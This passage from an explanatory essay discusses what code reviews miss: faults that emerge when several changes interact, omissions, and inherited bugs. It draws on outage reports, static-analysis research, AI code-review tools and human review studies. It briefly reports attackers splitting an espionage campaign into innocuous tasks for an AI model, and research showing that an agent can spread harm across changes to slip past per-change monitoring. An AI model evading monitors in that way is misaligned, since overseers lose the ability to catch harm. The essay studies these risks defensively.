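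To do this, they used a "killswitch" that disables individual rules. They had used it several times before, but never on a rule whose action was to run another set of rules. In an older version of Cloudflare's software, the code correctly skipped the disabled rule, then looked for the results the rule would have produced. There were none, and the program failed. This error "had existed undetected for many years". The affected customers' websites, which accounted for about 28 percent of the web traffic that Cloudflare served, returned errors for about 25 minutes.

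A reviewer of the second change would have seen an unneeded test tool being turned off. To foresee the failure, they would have had to read the unchanged code behind the killswitch and work out how it would handle this type of rule. The error was years old, so a cumulative diff of recent changes would not have contained it. A whole-state audit could have found it at any time in those years. Cloudflare notes that some programming languages have automatic checks that prevent this type of mistake, and its newer software, written in one of them, did not fail.

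The trigger may be a change to data, which a review of code changes would not cover. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* reports a failure at Google Cloud that began with a new policy entry containing blank fields. The blank fields reached code that could not handle them properly, and the program crashed repeatedly. Google said its engineers would have caught the fault in testing if they had used a feature flag, a switch for turning on new code gradually.

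A weakness left by one change can be very expensive when a later change activates it. According to the US financial regulator, the SEC (2013), the trading firm Knight Capital moved a section of code in 2005 and broke a function in the program that sent out its orders. The function was no longer supposed to be used, but Knight left it in place. In 2012, a badly executed update activated it, and the program could no longer detect when an order had been filled. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, it sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes, and Knight eventually lost more than $460 million. An audit between 2005 and 2012 could have found the broken function, although an auditor who knew it was unused might have given it a low priority.

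### Omission

Knight's engineers had meant to remove the function. According to the regulator's account, quoted in *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, the new code was supposed to replace the old function and reuse its *flag*, the signal that had once activated it. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and Knight didn't have anyone check the work, so on the eighth server the flag still activated the old function. A reviewer could have read every line of the new code, including the deletion of the old function, without discovering that a server had been missed.

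The missing step can also be an edit to a file that nobody thought to open. Cloudflare had a larger outage on November 18, 2025, about two weeks before the one caused by the killswitch. Prince (2025) explains in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* that Cloudflare detects automated visitors with a machine-learning model. The model uses a file of *features*, the traits it considers in each request, which a database query produced every five minutes. The query requested the columns of a particular table without specifying a database. This had caused no trouble because the query had access to only one.

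Then engineers changed the database's permissions so that users could see the descriptions of some underlying tables they could already access. The same query now also returned columns from a second database, which more than doubled the length of the file. The software that read the file had a fixed limit of 200 features, well above the 60 or so in use. When the longer file exceeded that limit, Cloudflare's newer software failed, disrupting much of the company's traffic for about three hours.

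The missing edit was a condition limiting the query to one database. The oversized file also activated an existing flaw in the software, which already handled such files badly. An audit of the result could have missed the problem at first, because Cloudflare's engineers were updating the database in stages and the query sometimes produced a good file and sometimes a bad one. The systems recovered and then failed again, which led the team to suspect an attack.

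In large organisations, the missing edit is often in another repository, a separately stored body of code. *WideSWE* (2026) collected 1,729,171 merged pull requests from 103 groups of related open-source projects, and 109,233 of them, or about 6 percent, explicitly linked to another repository in the same group. A link does not show that both repositories had to change, and only 192 cases met all the paper's requirements for testing coding agents, which included substantive changes in several repositories. In cases like these, a reviewer who sees only one repository's diff cannot tell whether the matching change exists.

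A repair can also need several changes before it is complete. *Backstitch* (2026) describes a system that repairs breaks in the records used to follow a request from one service to another. Some repairs go into shared libraries, which hold code that many programs use. Merging such a repair does not fix a program until that program moves to the new version of the library. Backstitch therefore closes a case only when the break is fixed at the affected call, not when the library's repair is merged.

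No diff can show a line that should have changed but didn't, so a reviewer has to infer it from what did change. Seeing the files that depend on the change helps, but following those dependencies is difficult. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that reviewers easily spot local errors but struggle to predict effects on distant parts of a project. A cumulative diff covers a longer period but still omits any line that nobody edited. Its main use here is to show whether the missing edit was made later in a separate change. A whole-state audit can compare the parts with each other. At Knight, comparing the code on all eight servers would have revealed the one that differed, but only if the audit covered the servers as well as the repository.

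### Accident and intent

These cases all appear to have been accidents. Someone could also spread harm over several changes on purpose, and the diffs might look the same. An auditor who finds passwords in the club's log can establish that two changes together put them there, but may not learn whether anyone planned it. Identifying the change that first made the state unsafe doesn't show intent either, because its author may not have known about the earlier change.

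Intent matters when estimating the risk. A team can use past failures to estimate how often changes will collide by chance, but those figures are of little use for predicting the actions of an author who wants the harm to occur and takes the review process into account. Intent also affects how the team should respond when it finds a fault. A deliberate fault is a reason to re-examine everything else from the same source, while an accidental one may need only a repair.

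Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how attackers used the company's AI model, Claude, by splitting their work into small tasks that seemed innocent and withholding the full context of what the tasks were for. Claude carried out an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the campaign, which targeted about thirty organisations and succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025 and attributed it with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

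In that case, humans with a harmful purpose gave the AI system only the separate parts of their plan. The tasks were steps in an attack on other organisations, rather than changes submitted to a team for review. But the weakness was similar, because judging each task by itself missed the purpose that connected them. Anthropic took ten days to map the full extent of the campaign, and says it is working on new ways to detect distributed attacks like this one.

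An agent could also spread harm over several changes itself. Hills, Caspary and Stickland (July 2026) found that this weakens monitoring that examines one change at a time, and that carrying information forward from earlier changes helps.

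## Who answers for problems that were already there

A reviewer who looks beyond the diff often finds faults that the author of the change did not create. For example, the sports club's reviewer might check the five-line diff against the database and discover that some members have two rows. The reviewer can ask the agent to repair the rows, tell the club about them, or say nothing and judge only the five lines. If a team makes one of these the rule for every review, it also decides which old faults its reviews will ever remove.

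### New, inherited and activated problems

Besides inherited and activated problems, a review can find *new* ones, which the change itself created. The club's diff gives an example of each, supposing that the booking page already had a fault of its own:

| Problem | Before the diff | After the diff | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| `find_member` returns lapsed members, contrary to the comment at the top of its file | Absent | Present | New |
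| The booking page sometimes gives two people the same court | Present and harmful | Unchanged | Inherited |
| Every staff account can read the log | Present, but the log held nothing private | Exposes mistyped passwords | Inherited and activated |

Answering for a problem can mean reporting it, fixing it, or waiting to merge until someone fixes it. Few people would dispute that the agent must fix `find_member` before its change is merged. Most would merge the change despite the double bookings, which it neither caused nor worsened, though the agent could still report them. The log setting is a harder case, since someone else chose it but staff can read passwords only because of the agent's new line.

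Whether the log problem counts as old depends on whether one compares the system's weaknesses or what staff can do. Every staff account could already read the log before the change, so that weakness is old, but staff could read other people's passwords only afterwards.

### Why "new" is hard to compute

Many teams leave this sorting to a *static analyser*, such as Facebook's Infer. These tools often warn wherever they cannot rule out a fault. Working through all the warnings for a medium-sized project can take weeks, so most industrial analysers let a team save the current list as a baseline and see only warnings that are not on it. The analyser then has to match an old warning to the baseline even after the code around it has moved.

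*Verification Modulo Versions* (Logozzo, Lahiri and colleagues, 2014) describes how this can go wrong in a tool that recognises warnings by line number. Its example uses *assertions*, statements in the code that some condition must be true at that point. Suppose an assertion a₀ on line 40 might fail, and its warning is in the baseline. A programmer then inserts another assertion that might fail, a₁, on line 40, which pushes a₀ down to line 41.

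| Line in the new version | Assertion | True status | What the tool does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | a₁ | New | Finds line 40 in the baseline and hides the warning |
| 41 | a₀ | Old | Finds no line 41 in the baseline and reports a new warning |

The tool gets both wrong. Logozzo and colleagues call this the worst case of an overly simple scheme, but they argue that any scheme that matches text will sometimes fail, because the baseline doesn't record why a warning was worth hiding.

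Other schemes produce different errors. The analyser FindBugs ignores line numbers and variable names. If the baseline has one warning of a certain type for a procedure, FindBugs will usually hide every warning of that type in the same procedure, including warnings about new faults. Infer matches warnings by fault type and by the parts of the error message that don't depend on location.

A tool can also compare what the two versions do. *Differential and cross-version program verification* (Lahiri, 2015) defines *relative correctness* to mean that the new version fails only on inputs that also made the old version fail. This is the second premise of the induction, applied to one input at a time.

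Lahiri's example is a function that copies text within a computer's memory. One version checks that there is room left before it reads the next character, and the other reads first. If there is no room and the source address is empty, only the version that reads first crashes. Replacing the version that checks first with the one that reads first therefore fails the test, while the opposite replacement, a repair, passes. A verifier can establish that the repair passes without knowing how much memory the copy has to fit into, but it would need much more information about the program to prove either version correct outright.

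### Assuming what the old version needed

Programs often rely on outside code that an analyser can't see, so it issues warnings about anything that code might do. The method that Logozzo and colleagues propose, *verification modulo versions*, works out what the old version needed from the outside code. It then assumes the same in the new version and reports whatever might still fail. They illustrate it with a short program and two possible successors:

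```text
Old version          Version A            Version B

y = g()              y = g()              y = g()
if *:                y = y - 2            z = y - 2
    assert y > 0     if *:                if *:
                         assert y > 0         assert z > -12
```

Here g is an outside function that returns a whole number, and the star stands for a choice that the analyser can't predict. The old version gets a warning because g might return zero or less. The assertion can't fail if g returns a positive number, so the tool stores the condition y > 0 and assumes it immediately after the call to g in each new version.

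In version A, g could return 1, which satisfies the assumption. Then y becomes −1 and the assertion fails, so the tool reports a fault. Version A always works only if g returns at least 3, a stricter requirement than the old version had. The assertion's text is unchanged, so a tool that compared text might have hidden the warning.

In version B, the assumption makes y at least 1 and z at least −1, which is above −12, so the tool reports nothing. A tool that compared text would probably have reported this assertion as new, because its line number and wording changed.

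The condition y > 0 is *sufficient* for the old version, because no run can fail when it is true. It isn't *necessary*, because a run that skips the assertion ends well even if y is negative. A necessary condition is true in every run that ends well, so the program is certain to fail when it is false. In the next example, y > 0 is necessary for the old version but not sufficient:

```text
Old version              New version

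y = g()                  y = g()
if *:                    if y is odd:
    assert y > 0             assert y > 0
else:                    else:
    assert false             assert y > 1
```

The old version succeeds only if it takes the first branch with a positive y, because the other branch always fails. When the tool assumes y > 0 in the new version, an odd y passes the first assertion, and an even y, being at least 2, passes the second. No assertion can fail, so the new version adds no fault and also repairs the old one.

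Logozzo and colleagues prove a theorem about each type of condition:

| Condition assumed | Informative result | What it proves | Effect of a badly inferred condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Something still fails | The new version needs more from the outside code than the old one did | If the condition is too strong, the tool misses new faults: storing y > 10 would hide the fault in version A |
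| Necessary | Nothing fails | The new version is correct whenever the outside code behaves as it did in the old version's good runs | If the condition is too weak, the tool repeats warnings about old faults |

Sufficient conditions are therefore useful for finding new faults, and necessary conditions for showing that there are no new faults. Neither shows that a program is free of faults. For example, an unchanged copy of the first program would produce no warning under the assumption y > 0, but it would still fail if g returned zero.

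The method could also hide an activated problem. The tool assumes the stored condition holds after every call to g, without requiring proof that g meets it. If g is part of the same codebase and a change makes it return zero, this assumption could hide the resulting failure in g's callers. Someone would have to check g against the condition separately.

Logozzo and colleagues built the method into cccheck, an analyser used at Microsoft. They used necessary conditions because these are easier to infer well. They tested it on the three largest projects in ActorFx, an open-source framework, using versions about three months apart. Warnings fell by 72.6 percent, from 826 to 226. They then spent a couple of hours adding 153 *contracts*, written statements of what a piece of code requires and guarantees. This brought the count to zero, and they found some real bugs in the process.

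The remaining warnings still needed sorting. In a larger Microsoft codebase, the researchers examined 53 remaining warnings from four projects, and only 13 came from new assumptions in the code. The others came from limits in how the tool inferred conditions or matched them between versions. For instance, it matched functions by name, so a renamed function lost its stored conditions and counted as new.

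### Facebook's nightly list

Even a correct list of old faults does little good if nobody acts on it. When Facebook first introduced Infer, its team ran the analysis nightly on the whole Android codebase. The team reviewed the results by hand and assigned 20 to 30 faults to the developers who seemed best able to fix them. The team believed that fewer than 20 percent of the warnings were false, yet the developers fixed almost none of the faults. The team then had Infer comment on diffs during code review. The analysis and the rate of false warnings stayed the same, but developers now fixed more than 70 percent of the faults Infer reported.

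Facebook's developers gave two explanations. The first is that a report about an unrelated fault makes a developer switch from one problem to another, which is slow and disruptive, whereas during review the developer is already thinking about the code in question. The second is that it is hard to find the right person to handle an old fault. Whoever caused it may have left the company, and someone who knows the code may have no current reason to work on it. A fault in a new diff is usually relevant to the diff's author.

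Facebook did not randomly assign faults to the nightly list or to review, and the nightly figure rests on 20 to 30 cases. Still, chance alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap. If developers had a 70 percent chance of fixing each of 20 faults independently, the probability that they fixed two or fewer would be less than one in ten million.

Other differences between the two groups are harder to rule out. The nightly list contained faults already in the shared code, many of which had probably been there for some time without causing an obvious failure, while the review comments concerned unmerged code. Logozzo and colleagues note that programmers trust old code more after long testing and use, and may leave a known bug alone to avoid compatibility problems. The comparison can't separate the effect of timing from the effects of a fault's age and of who receives the report.

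### What AI review tools do with inherited bugs

The makers of AI review tools have chosen different rules. OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* (2025) recommends instructing Codex, the company's coding agent, to "flag only actionable issues introduced by the pull request" when it reviews code. The sample scripts give the model the diff, with five lines of context around each edit, and access to a copy of the repository. The model may therefore use old code to judge the change, but should not report faults that were already there.

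OpenAI's *Review code changes for security* describes the same limit for security reviews. This type of review looks for regressions from one set of changes, covering each changed source file and the code that directly supports it. Checking the whole repository requires a separate scan.

Anthropic's command for security reviews has an even more explicit rule in its prompt, *security-review.md*: "Do not comment on existing security concerns." The prompt also excludes outdated third-party libraries and passwords or keys stored on disk, on the grounds that the libraries are managed separately and the passwords and keys "are handled by other processes". A team that uses the command without those other processes may have nobody checking for either problem.

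Anthropic's automatic reviewer for pull requests reports some inherited bugs. Anthropic's *Code Review* lists three labels for findings: "Important" for a bug that the author should fix before merging, "Nit" for a minor issue, and "Pre-existing" for a bug that the pull request did not introduce. Pre-existing bugs appear as gray notices and are counted separately. No finding blocks a merge by default, but a team can write a check that uses the counts to block one. The check could block changes that introduce important bugs and ignore inherited ones, or it could apply a stricter rule.

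Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* gives an example from TrueNAS, a maker of storage software. A pull request reorganised some code for encrypted storage, and the reviewer found an older bug in adjacent code that was silently wiping the stored encryption keys every time the system synchronised. A rule to report only issues the change introduced would have excluded this bug. Anthropic presents the case as a success but gives no fix rate for pre-existing bugs, so it isn't clear how often developers act on these reports.

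One reason to leave inherited bugs out is that each comment takes up an author's attention. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that OpenAI's reviewer accepts missing some bugs in return for fewer unhelpful comments. They want findings that maximise this value:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

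Suppose a comment has an 80 percent chance of being correct, a repair would save 100 minutes of later work, checking the comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes 20 more. If someone always acts on a correct comment, the average net saving is 80 − 10 − 4 = 66 minutes. If authors act on 70 percent of correct comments, the saving from repairs falls from 80 minutes to 56, and the net saving to 42. If they act on only 5 percent, repairs save 4 minutes and the net is −10, so the comment wastes time even though the fault is probably real.

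The same calculation also shows when an inherited bug is worth reporting. If a repair would save 1,000 minutes, the comment is worth 26 minutes even when authors act on only 5 percent of such comments. A reviewer that reported only severe inherited bugs could therefore do better than one that ignored them all.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may start to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety. The rule about introduced issues makes this mistake more serious, because a clean review then means only that the reviewer found nothing wrong with the change. The system may still contain old faults that the reviewer noticed but did not report.

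### The case for answering only for what one adds

The argument for limiting authors' duties to new problems has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People should answer for what they control, and authors control their changes but not the state that those changes enter.
2. Repairing old faults in the same change makes it larger, harder to review and more likely to break something.
3. Developers rarely act on reports of old faults unrelated to their current work.
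4. If no change adds a fault, the number of faults can't rise, and it falls as people rewrite old code.
5. Therefore, a review should hold authors only to the problems their changes add, and someone else should deal with the rest separately.

The first premise is most convincing when the author is new to the code. A developer who fixes a spelling mistake in a ten-year-old file did not introduce the file's other faults and may not understand them. If editing the file made the developer responsible for them all, people would have a reason to avoid the worst files.

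The second premise fits Google's advice to keep changes small, and an experiment with AI agents gives it some support. Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) describes a pipeline in which one agent writes code, another reviews it and a third makes the requested fixes. In one case, a strong agent fixed a fault in how a web browser read colour values, and its code passed all the tests, but the review process then broke it. Imbue found that reviewers raised legitimate issues, but a weaker fixing agent sometimes made changes that went beyond them. Gentler instructions to the fixing agent reduced the damage. Across the experiment, review made no statistically significant difference to the average score, so the case shows how extra repairs can go wrong but not how much harm they do overall.

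Facebook's figures are the main evidence for the third premise, but they support it only in part. They show that developers ignored old faults when they received them in a list outside their current work. Infer usually reported only new faults during review, so the figures don't show whether authors would also ignore an old fault that a reviewer pointed out in the function they were editing. They would have the code fresh in mind, and the fault might well be relevant.

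Sonar, the company behind the code analyser SonarQube, bases a policy on the fourth premise. Its standard *quality gate*, a set of conditions that code has to meet, applies to new code, meaning lines added or changed since a chosen baseline. The gate doesn't cover an old fault until someone edits the code that contains it. Sonar expects the old faults to disappear gradually as ordinary work replaces much of the old code.

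How quickly old faults get repaired depends on which code developers edit. If they rewrote a random 20 percent of the code each year and repaired every fault in it, 100 old faults would fall to about 33 after five years (100 × 0.8⁵). But developers edit some files every week and leave others alone for years, and a file nobody edits keeps all its faults. The error behind Cloudflare's killswitch had been in such code for years when a change elsewhere triggered it.

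The fourth premise also depends on counting faults. But a fault can become more harmful without changing the count, as happened when the club's open log began to collect passwords. The count may also miss gradual slowdowns.

### Faults that nobody owns

Under the conclusion, "someone else" is responsible for old faults, but many teams have no such person. Authors can cite the rule, reviewers can say the authors are responsible, and if a tool hides inherited warnings, nobody is reminded that someone needs to deal with them. Logozzo and colleagues report that over more than five years of use, cccheck's ordinary baseline hid too many warnings, including interesting ones.

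A team can answer this objection by naming an owner for the existing faults. Facebook did so with Zoncolan, a tool that looks for security faults in its website's code. Programmers see warnings about their own diffs, while security engineers receive the full list for the existing code, decide which faults matter and assign the repairs with guidance. In one six-month period, Facebook fixed 211 severe faults found in diffs and 122 found in the existing code. Facebook had hired these engineers to look for such faults, so the reports were relevant to their work. Naming an owner therefore works only if a team pays for people, or agents, whose job includes dealing with old faults.

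### Activated problems

An activated problem can get through review even when every part of the system has an owner. The author of the new change can say the weakness was already there, and the owner of the old code can say it was harmless until the change. A reviewer who follows the rule about introduced issues could accept both statements and approve the change.

The solution is to assign the two duties separately. The author of the activating change is in the best position to prevent the harm, because the harm has not happened yet and holding back or undoing that one change will stop it. The owner of the old code is usually in the best position to repair the weakness, which would otherwise remain until another change activates it. At the club, the agent's change should wait until someone restricts access to the log or the agent removes the new line. If the agent removes the line, all staff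 can still open the log, so the log's owner should still restrict access.

This division applies even if the author did not know about the weakness. Blame, however, depends on what the author could have found out. The comment at the top of the club's file gave the agent a fair chance to discover the login fault, but it had less chance of guessing that visitors type passwords into the email box. Cloudflare's engineers used their killswitch for its intended purpose, so blaming them for the error behind it would make little sense. They were still the people who could end the outage by reversing the change.

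A team can also make some activated problems count as new ones by writing down a local rule. Anthropic's documentation for Code Review includes a sample instruction that log lines must not contain email addresses. Under that rule, the club's new log line is a new fault by itself, and the reviewer doesn't need to know who can read the log or what visitors type. But the club would have to think of the rule first, and the rule would forbid some harmless log lines.

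### An agent that inherits its own work

The argument's first premise is weakest when the same agent made the earlier changes. Suppose an agent makes 50 changes in a week, each with one fault, and reviewers catch 80 percent of the faults, so ten get through. When the agent submits its 51st change, those ten are already there, so they count as inherited. Under the rule, the agent has no duty to repair them, and a reviewer who sees them should say nothing.

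How soon an agent's work counts as pre-existing depends on the baseline used for the review. Anthropic's *Catch security issues as Claude writes code* describes a plugin that reviews changes Claude makes during a working session. The plugin records the state of the files each time the user sends a message, and when Claude finishes responding, a separate model call reviews the difference. If a user asks for request logging in one message and a login page in the next, the second review's diff shows only the login page because its baseline already includes the logging, even though the same agent wrote both in the same session.

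Another layer of the plugin covers part of this gap. When Claude commits or pushes its work, a deeper review also checks related code, such as the functions that call the changed ones. A later review of the pull request can cover the whole branch. But once the branch merges, its code becomes part of the baseline for the next pull request.

A team can define "new" so that an agent is not excused for faults in its own earlier work. It could use the last audited state as the baseline, so that any fault introduced since then still counts as new after later changes. In the example, all ten faults would still count against the agent's work if nobody had audited the code during that week. The team could also use Git's record of who wrote each line and hold the agent responsible for all the code it wrote. This record is less useful when a fault comes from the interaction between different authors'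 lines, or from an omission, where the fault may be in a line that nobody changed.

Facebook's reasons for sparing authors from old faults also apply less to agents. A team can start a fresh agent for each old fault and give it the relevant files, so nobody has to interrupt other work to write the repair. A person may still have to review the repair, though, and reviewers have limited attention. Facebook's fix rates are for human developers, so they don't show how often agents would repair old faults correctly.

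### Whether old problems lead to new ones

People who argue for judging only additions treat the existing state as a fixed background. But if poor code leads people to write more poor code, leaving old problems alone makes new ones more likely. Programmers often call the accumulated shortcuts in a codebase *technical debt* because they make later work harder.

In *The Broken Windows Theory Applies to Technical Debt*, Levén, Broman and colleagues tested whether existing technical debt leads developers to add more. The title refers to a theory in criminology that visible signs of past crime, such as a broken window, encourage more of it. In a controlled experiment, 29 developers added features to systems with either a lot of technical debt or little. In the systems with more debt, developers were more likely to write their own version of something the system already had, choose uninformative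 variable names, and introduce other weaknesses that SonarQube detects.

The experiment deliberately varied the amount of debt, so it is better evidence of cause than a survey of existing projects would be. But it was small, and it measured code quality rather than security faults or failures in use. If the effect holds more widely, an author who adds a duplicate function to a messy file is responsible for the duplicate, but the owner of the mess is partly responsible for how often such duplicates appear. A team that reviews only additions would keep correcting duplicates one at a time, when cleaning up the file might prevent many of them.

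## What studies of human code review show

Researchers have studied for decades which faults human reviewers notice in other people's code. Some of the studies below varied something related to scope, such as how the author divided the change or which file came first. Others compared real past reviews that caught a fault with those that missed one. None tested scope directly by giving two groups of reviewers the same change, showing one group only the diff and the other the unchanged code as well, and counting the faults each group missed.

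### Faults with scattered evidence

The club's login fault is hard to see because half the evidence is in `find_member` and half is on the login page. Dunsmore, Roper and Wood (2000), in *Object-oriented inspection in the face of delocalisation*, call such faults *delocalised*, meaning a reader needs information from several parts of the software to recognise them. They studied object-oriented code, which programmers divide into classes containing many small functions. A class can inherit functions from another class, so a reader may have to open several files to learn what one line does. In one of their examples, a short function checks whether an email address belongs to a registered user. To judge the line that compares the addresses, an inspector has to know what three other functions do and whether one of them was inherited.

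In the team's first experiment, 47 third-year computer science students inspected code for 20 known faults. The researchers afterwards classified nine of the faults as delocalised, meaning that an inspector needed knowledge from outside the class under inspection to find them. The average discovery rate was 51 percent for these nine and 76 percent for the other eleven. All 47 students missed the same two faults, both of them delocalised.

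The difference was measured, but scattered evidence may not be its only cause. The researchers identified the delocalised group after seeing the results, and those faults may also have been harder in other ways. Three of the nine were easy to find, with discovery rates between 74 and 100 percent.

The team then ran a second experiment, with 64 students, to try to help inspectors with the scattered evidence. Some inspectors followed a systematic method. They started with the classes that depended least on others, traced every reference to outside code, and wrote a short description of what each function did. They could then consult the description instead of rereading the function, much as Infer uses its stored summaries. The others read the code however they liked. Inspectors in the two groups found similar numbers of faults on average, but the systematic group collectively found every fault,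 while the other group missed some.

A third experiment compared three methods, with 23 students using each. The code contained 14 faults, eight of them delocalised:

| Method | Average faults found | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a checklist of questions about each class and function | 7.3 | 72 |
| Trace references and describe each function | 6.2 | 77 |
| Follow a typical use of the program, such as cancelling a booking, through the code | 5.7 | 82 |

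If the methods were equally good, differences this large would arise by chance about 9 percent of the time, so the ranking is uncertain. But the two methods that had inspectors look furthest into the surrounding code showed no overall advantage in sessions of about 90 minutes. All 69 students missed the same fault. The researchers also noticed that faults of omission, where something necessary is missing from the code, seemed difficult to find with any of the methods, though this observation is based on three faults.

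In *Associating working memory capacity and code change ordering with code review performance* (2019), Baum, Schneider and Alberto Bacchelli tested whether delocalised faults are hard to find because of limits on working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind during a task. They measured participants' working memory and had them review one small and two larger changes that contained planted faults. Participants with more working memory tended to find more of the delocalised faults, although the association was moderate and other factors influenced it. There was almost no association for other kinds of fault. Reviews of the small change were significantly more effective than reviews of the larger ones.

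If working memory is the limit, showing a reviewer more code may not be enough. The club's reviewer could have both files open and still miss the login fault if they didn't think to compare a condition in one with a missing check in the other.

### What reviewers talk about at Microsoft and Google

Students who inspect unfamiliar code may struggle more than professionals who work on it every day. Bacchelli and Bird, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), studied professionals at Microsoft. They observed and interviewed 17 employees who were reviewing changes, classified 570 review comments, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers and testers.

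Forty-four percent of the programmers and testers ranked finding faults as their main reason for reviewing code, more than chose any other reason. But only 78 of the 570 comments, or 14 percent, were about faults. Most of these concerned small logic errors, and only six raised a high-level problem. Suggestions for improving the code, such as making it easier to read, made up 29 percent of all the comments.

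These percentages don't show how many faults the reviewers missed, because code with few faults would also receive few comments about them. The sample included only discussions with at least two comments, so it left out any fault that a reviewer reported once and the author fixed without replying.

The difficulty that interviewees raised most clearly was understanding the change. In the survey, 91 percent of respondents said that unfamiliar files took longer to review. One respondent explained that reviewing a small, unfamiliar change often means reading "much more code than that being reviewed". Respondents said that finding faults required more understanding than any other purpose of review.

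Of the reviewers Bacchelli and Bird surveyed, 82 percent said that people who knew the files gave different feedback, which was usually deeper and more likely to identify subtle faults. Two people can therefore bring very different amounts of context to the same diff, because one of them remembers the unchanged code. This finding is the reviewers' opinion, since Bacchelli and Bird did not count the faults each group found.

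*Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) draws on logs of about nine million reviewed changes at Google from January 2014 to July 2016. The median change modified 24 lines, and about 90 percent of changes modified fewer than ten files. Fewer than a quarter had more than one reviewer. The median review took less than four hours in total, while earlier research found medians of roughly 15 to 20 hours for projects at AMD, Microsoft and Chrome OS.

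Google's process is thus a good example of narrow, fast review on a large scale. The logs record what reviewers did but not what they missed, so they can't be used to measure how well the process catches faults. In a small survey about recent changes, all 44 respondents agreed that code review at Google was valuable overall, but only two said the comments on their change had found a bug. They may have valued review for other reasons. An early employee who introduced code review at Google told the researchers that its main purpose was to make developers write code that others could understand.

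### One large change or two smaller ones

Google's advice to keep changes small and separate is easier to test than its overall process. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (Di Biase and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with 28 professional developers and graduate students. The participants first familiarised themselves with a game of about 3,000 lines by adding three features to it. They then reviewed about 100 changed lines in seven files. The changes both gave one of the game's enemies new behaviour and moved a function that all the enemies used into a shared class. The researchers planted three faults.

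Half of the participants received all the lines in one pull request, and the other half received them in two, one for each job. Everyone could browse the rest of the game's code on GitHub.

| Total for 14 reviewers | One pull request | Two pull requests | Probability of a difference this large by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| False reports of faults | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
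| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |

Reviewers did not find more faults when the change was split. On average, the 14 people given one pull request found 48 percent of the three faults, and the 14 given two found 40 percent. Review times were similar, and only one participant found the third fault. The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

The drop in false reports is the clearest result, but it is based on seven comments. Di Biase and colleagues tested several outcomes, which raises the chance of a statistical false positive, and chose not to correct for this. The drop would not be statistically significant after a common correction for the three outcomes in the table.

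The researchers also watched recordings of the participants' screens to see what each person did before reporting a fault. Participants with one pull request looked for context, such as the code that called a changed function, before 12 of their 20 correct reports. Those with two pull requests did so before 13 of 17. One participant with the single pull request wrongly reported that only one class used a certain function. A search of the unchanged code would have shown that other classes used it too.

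This experiment varied how the author divided the work into pull requests but kept the amount of available code the same. Every reviewer with two pull requests saw both, so the results don't show what would happen if different people reviewed the two parts.

### Security faults that reviewers caught or missed

Researchers running an experiment know which faults are in the code because they planted or identified them beforehand, but in a real project a missed fault becomes visible only when someone finds it later. Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, used later discoveries to study Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system. They searched the comments in about 405,000 reviews for security terms, then read the results and confirmed 516 reviews that had caught a security fault. To find reviews that had missed one, they traced 239 security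 faults that the project had already fixed back to 374 reviews that had approved the code responsible.

Some kinds of fault appeared almost entirely in one group:

| Kind of fault | Reviews that caught it | Reviews that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
| Failure to release memory or another resource after use | 71 | 4 |
| Poor coordination between parts that run at the same time | 109 | 13 |
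| Failure to check input properly | 9 | 72 |
| Faulty control over who may do what | 8 | 58 |
| Use of a resource after its release | 3 | 62 |

Two of these rows concern the release of resources, and their results are nearly opposite. A reviewer can often spot a missing release by reading a few lines, but may have to follow a resource through distant parts of the code to see that the program uses it after releasing it. Paul and colleagues similarly concluded from their own reading of the faults that reviewers tended to catch those visible in a few lines and to miss those that required running the program or understanding more of its code.

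The way the study collected the two groups may exaggerate the contrast. A reviewer can object to a dangerous function on sight, even if it would never have caused a security problem. But if the reviewer lets it pass and no problem follows, it isn't counted as a miss. For the same reason, the 516 catches and 374 misses don't give a catch rate of 58 percent. The comparison between kinds of fault is informative, but the percentage for any one kind depends partly on the search method.

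Paul and colleagues also built a statistical model of what separated the two groups. The strongest predictor was the number of directories a change touched, and reviewers were less likely to catch the fault when there were more of them. Reviewers did better when they had done a larger share of the file's earlier reviews, which fits the Microsoft respondents' view of familiarity. They also caught the fault more often in longer reviews.

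Faults in changes marked as bug fixes had 4.55 times the odds of being caught. For example, if reviewers caught half of the faults in other changes, they would catch about 82 percent of those in bug fixes (odds of 4.55 to 1). Paul and colleagues suggest that reviewers are more careful with bug fixes.

Reviewers who had done more reviews overall were slightly less likely to catch a security fault. They may have been tired or rushed, or ordinary reviewing may not teach people to recognise security faults. The study can't show which explanation is right.

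A change that spans more directories gives the reviewer more new code to check, which is different from more context. The Chromium study measured how far each change spread but did not record how much unchanged code the reviewers read, so its result for directories isn't necessarily an argument against wide review.

### The order in which reviewers see files

Even a reviewer who can see the whole change may not give every part equal attention. Common review tools list changed files alphabetically, and most reviewers start at the top. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan and colleagues, 2022) suggests that reviewers may use up their working memory on the first files and have less left for the last ones. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) reports that the 106 participants in Fregnan and colleagues' experiment were 64 percent more likely to find bugs in the first file than in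 the last.

Rahman and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 330,343 pull requests from 182 GitHub projects. They found that 56.7 percent of changed files in first position were later involved in a bug fix, compared with 61.5 percent of those in thirtieth position. The trend fits the experiment, but it is small and might have another cause. Alphabetical order also sorts files by folder and name, and some folders may contain more fragile code than others. The pull requests averaged only about 2.3 files each, so few had a thirtieth file.

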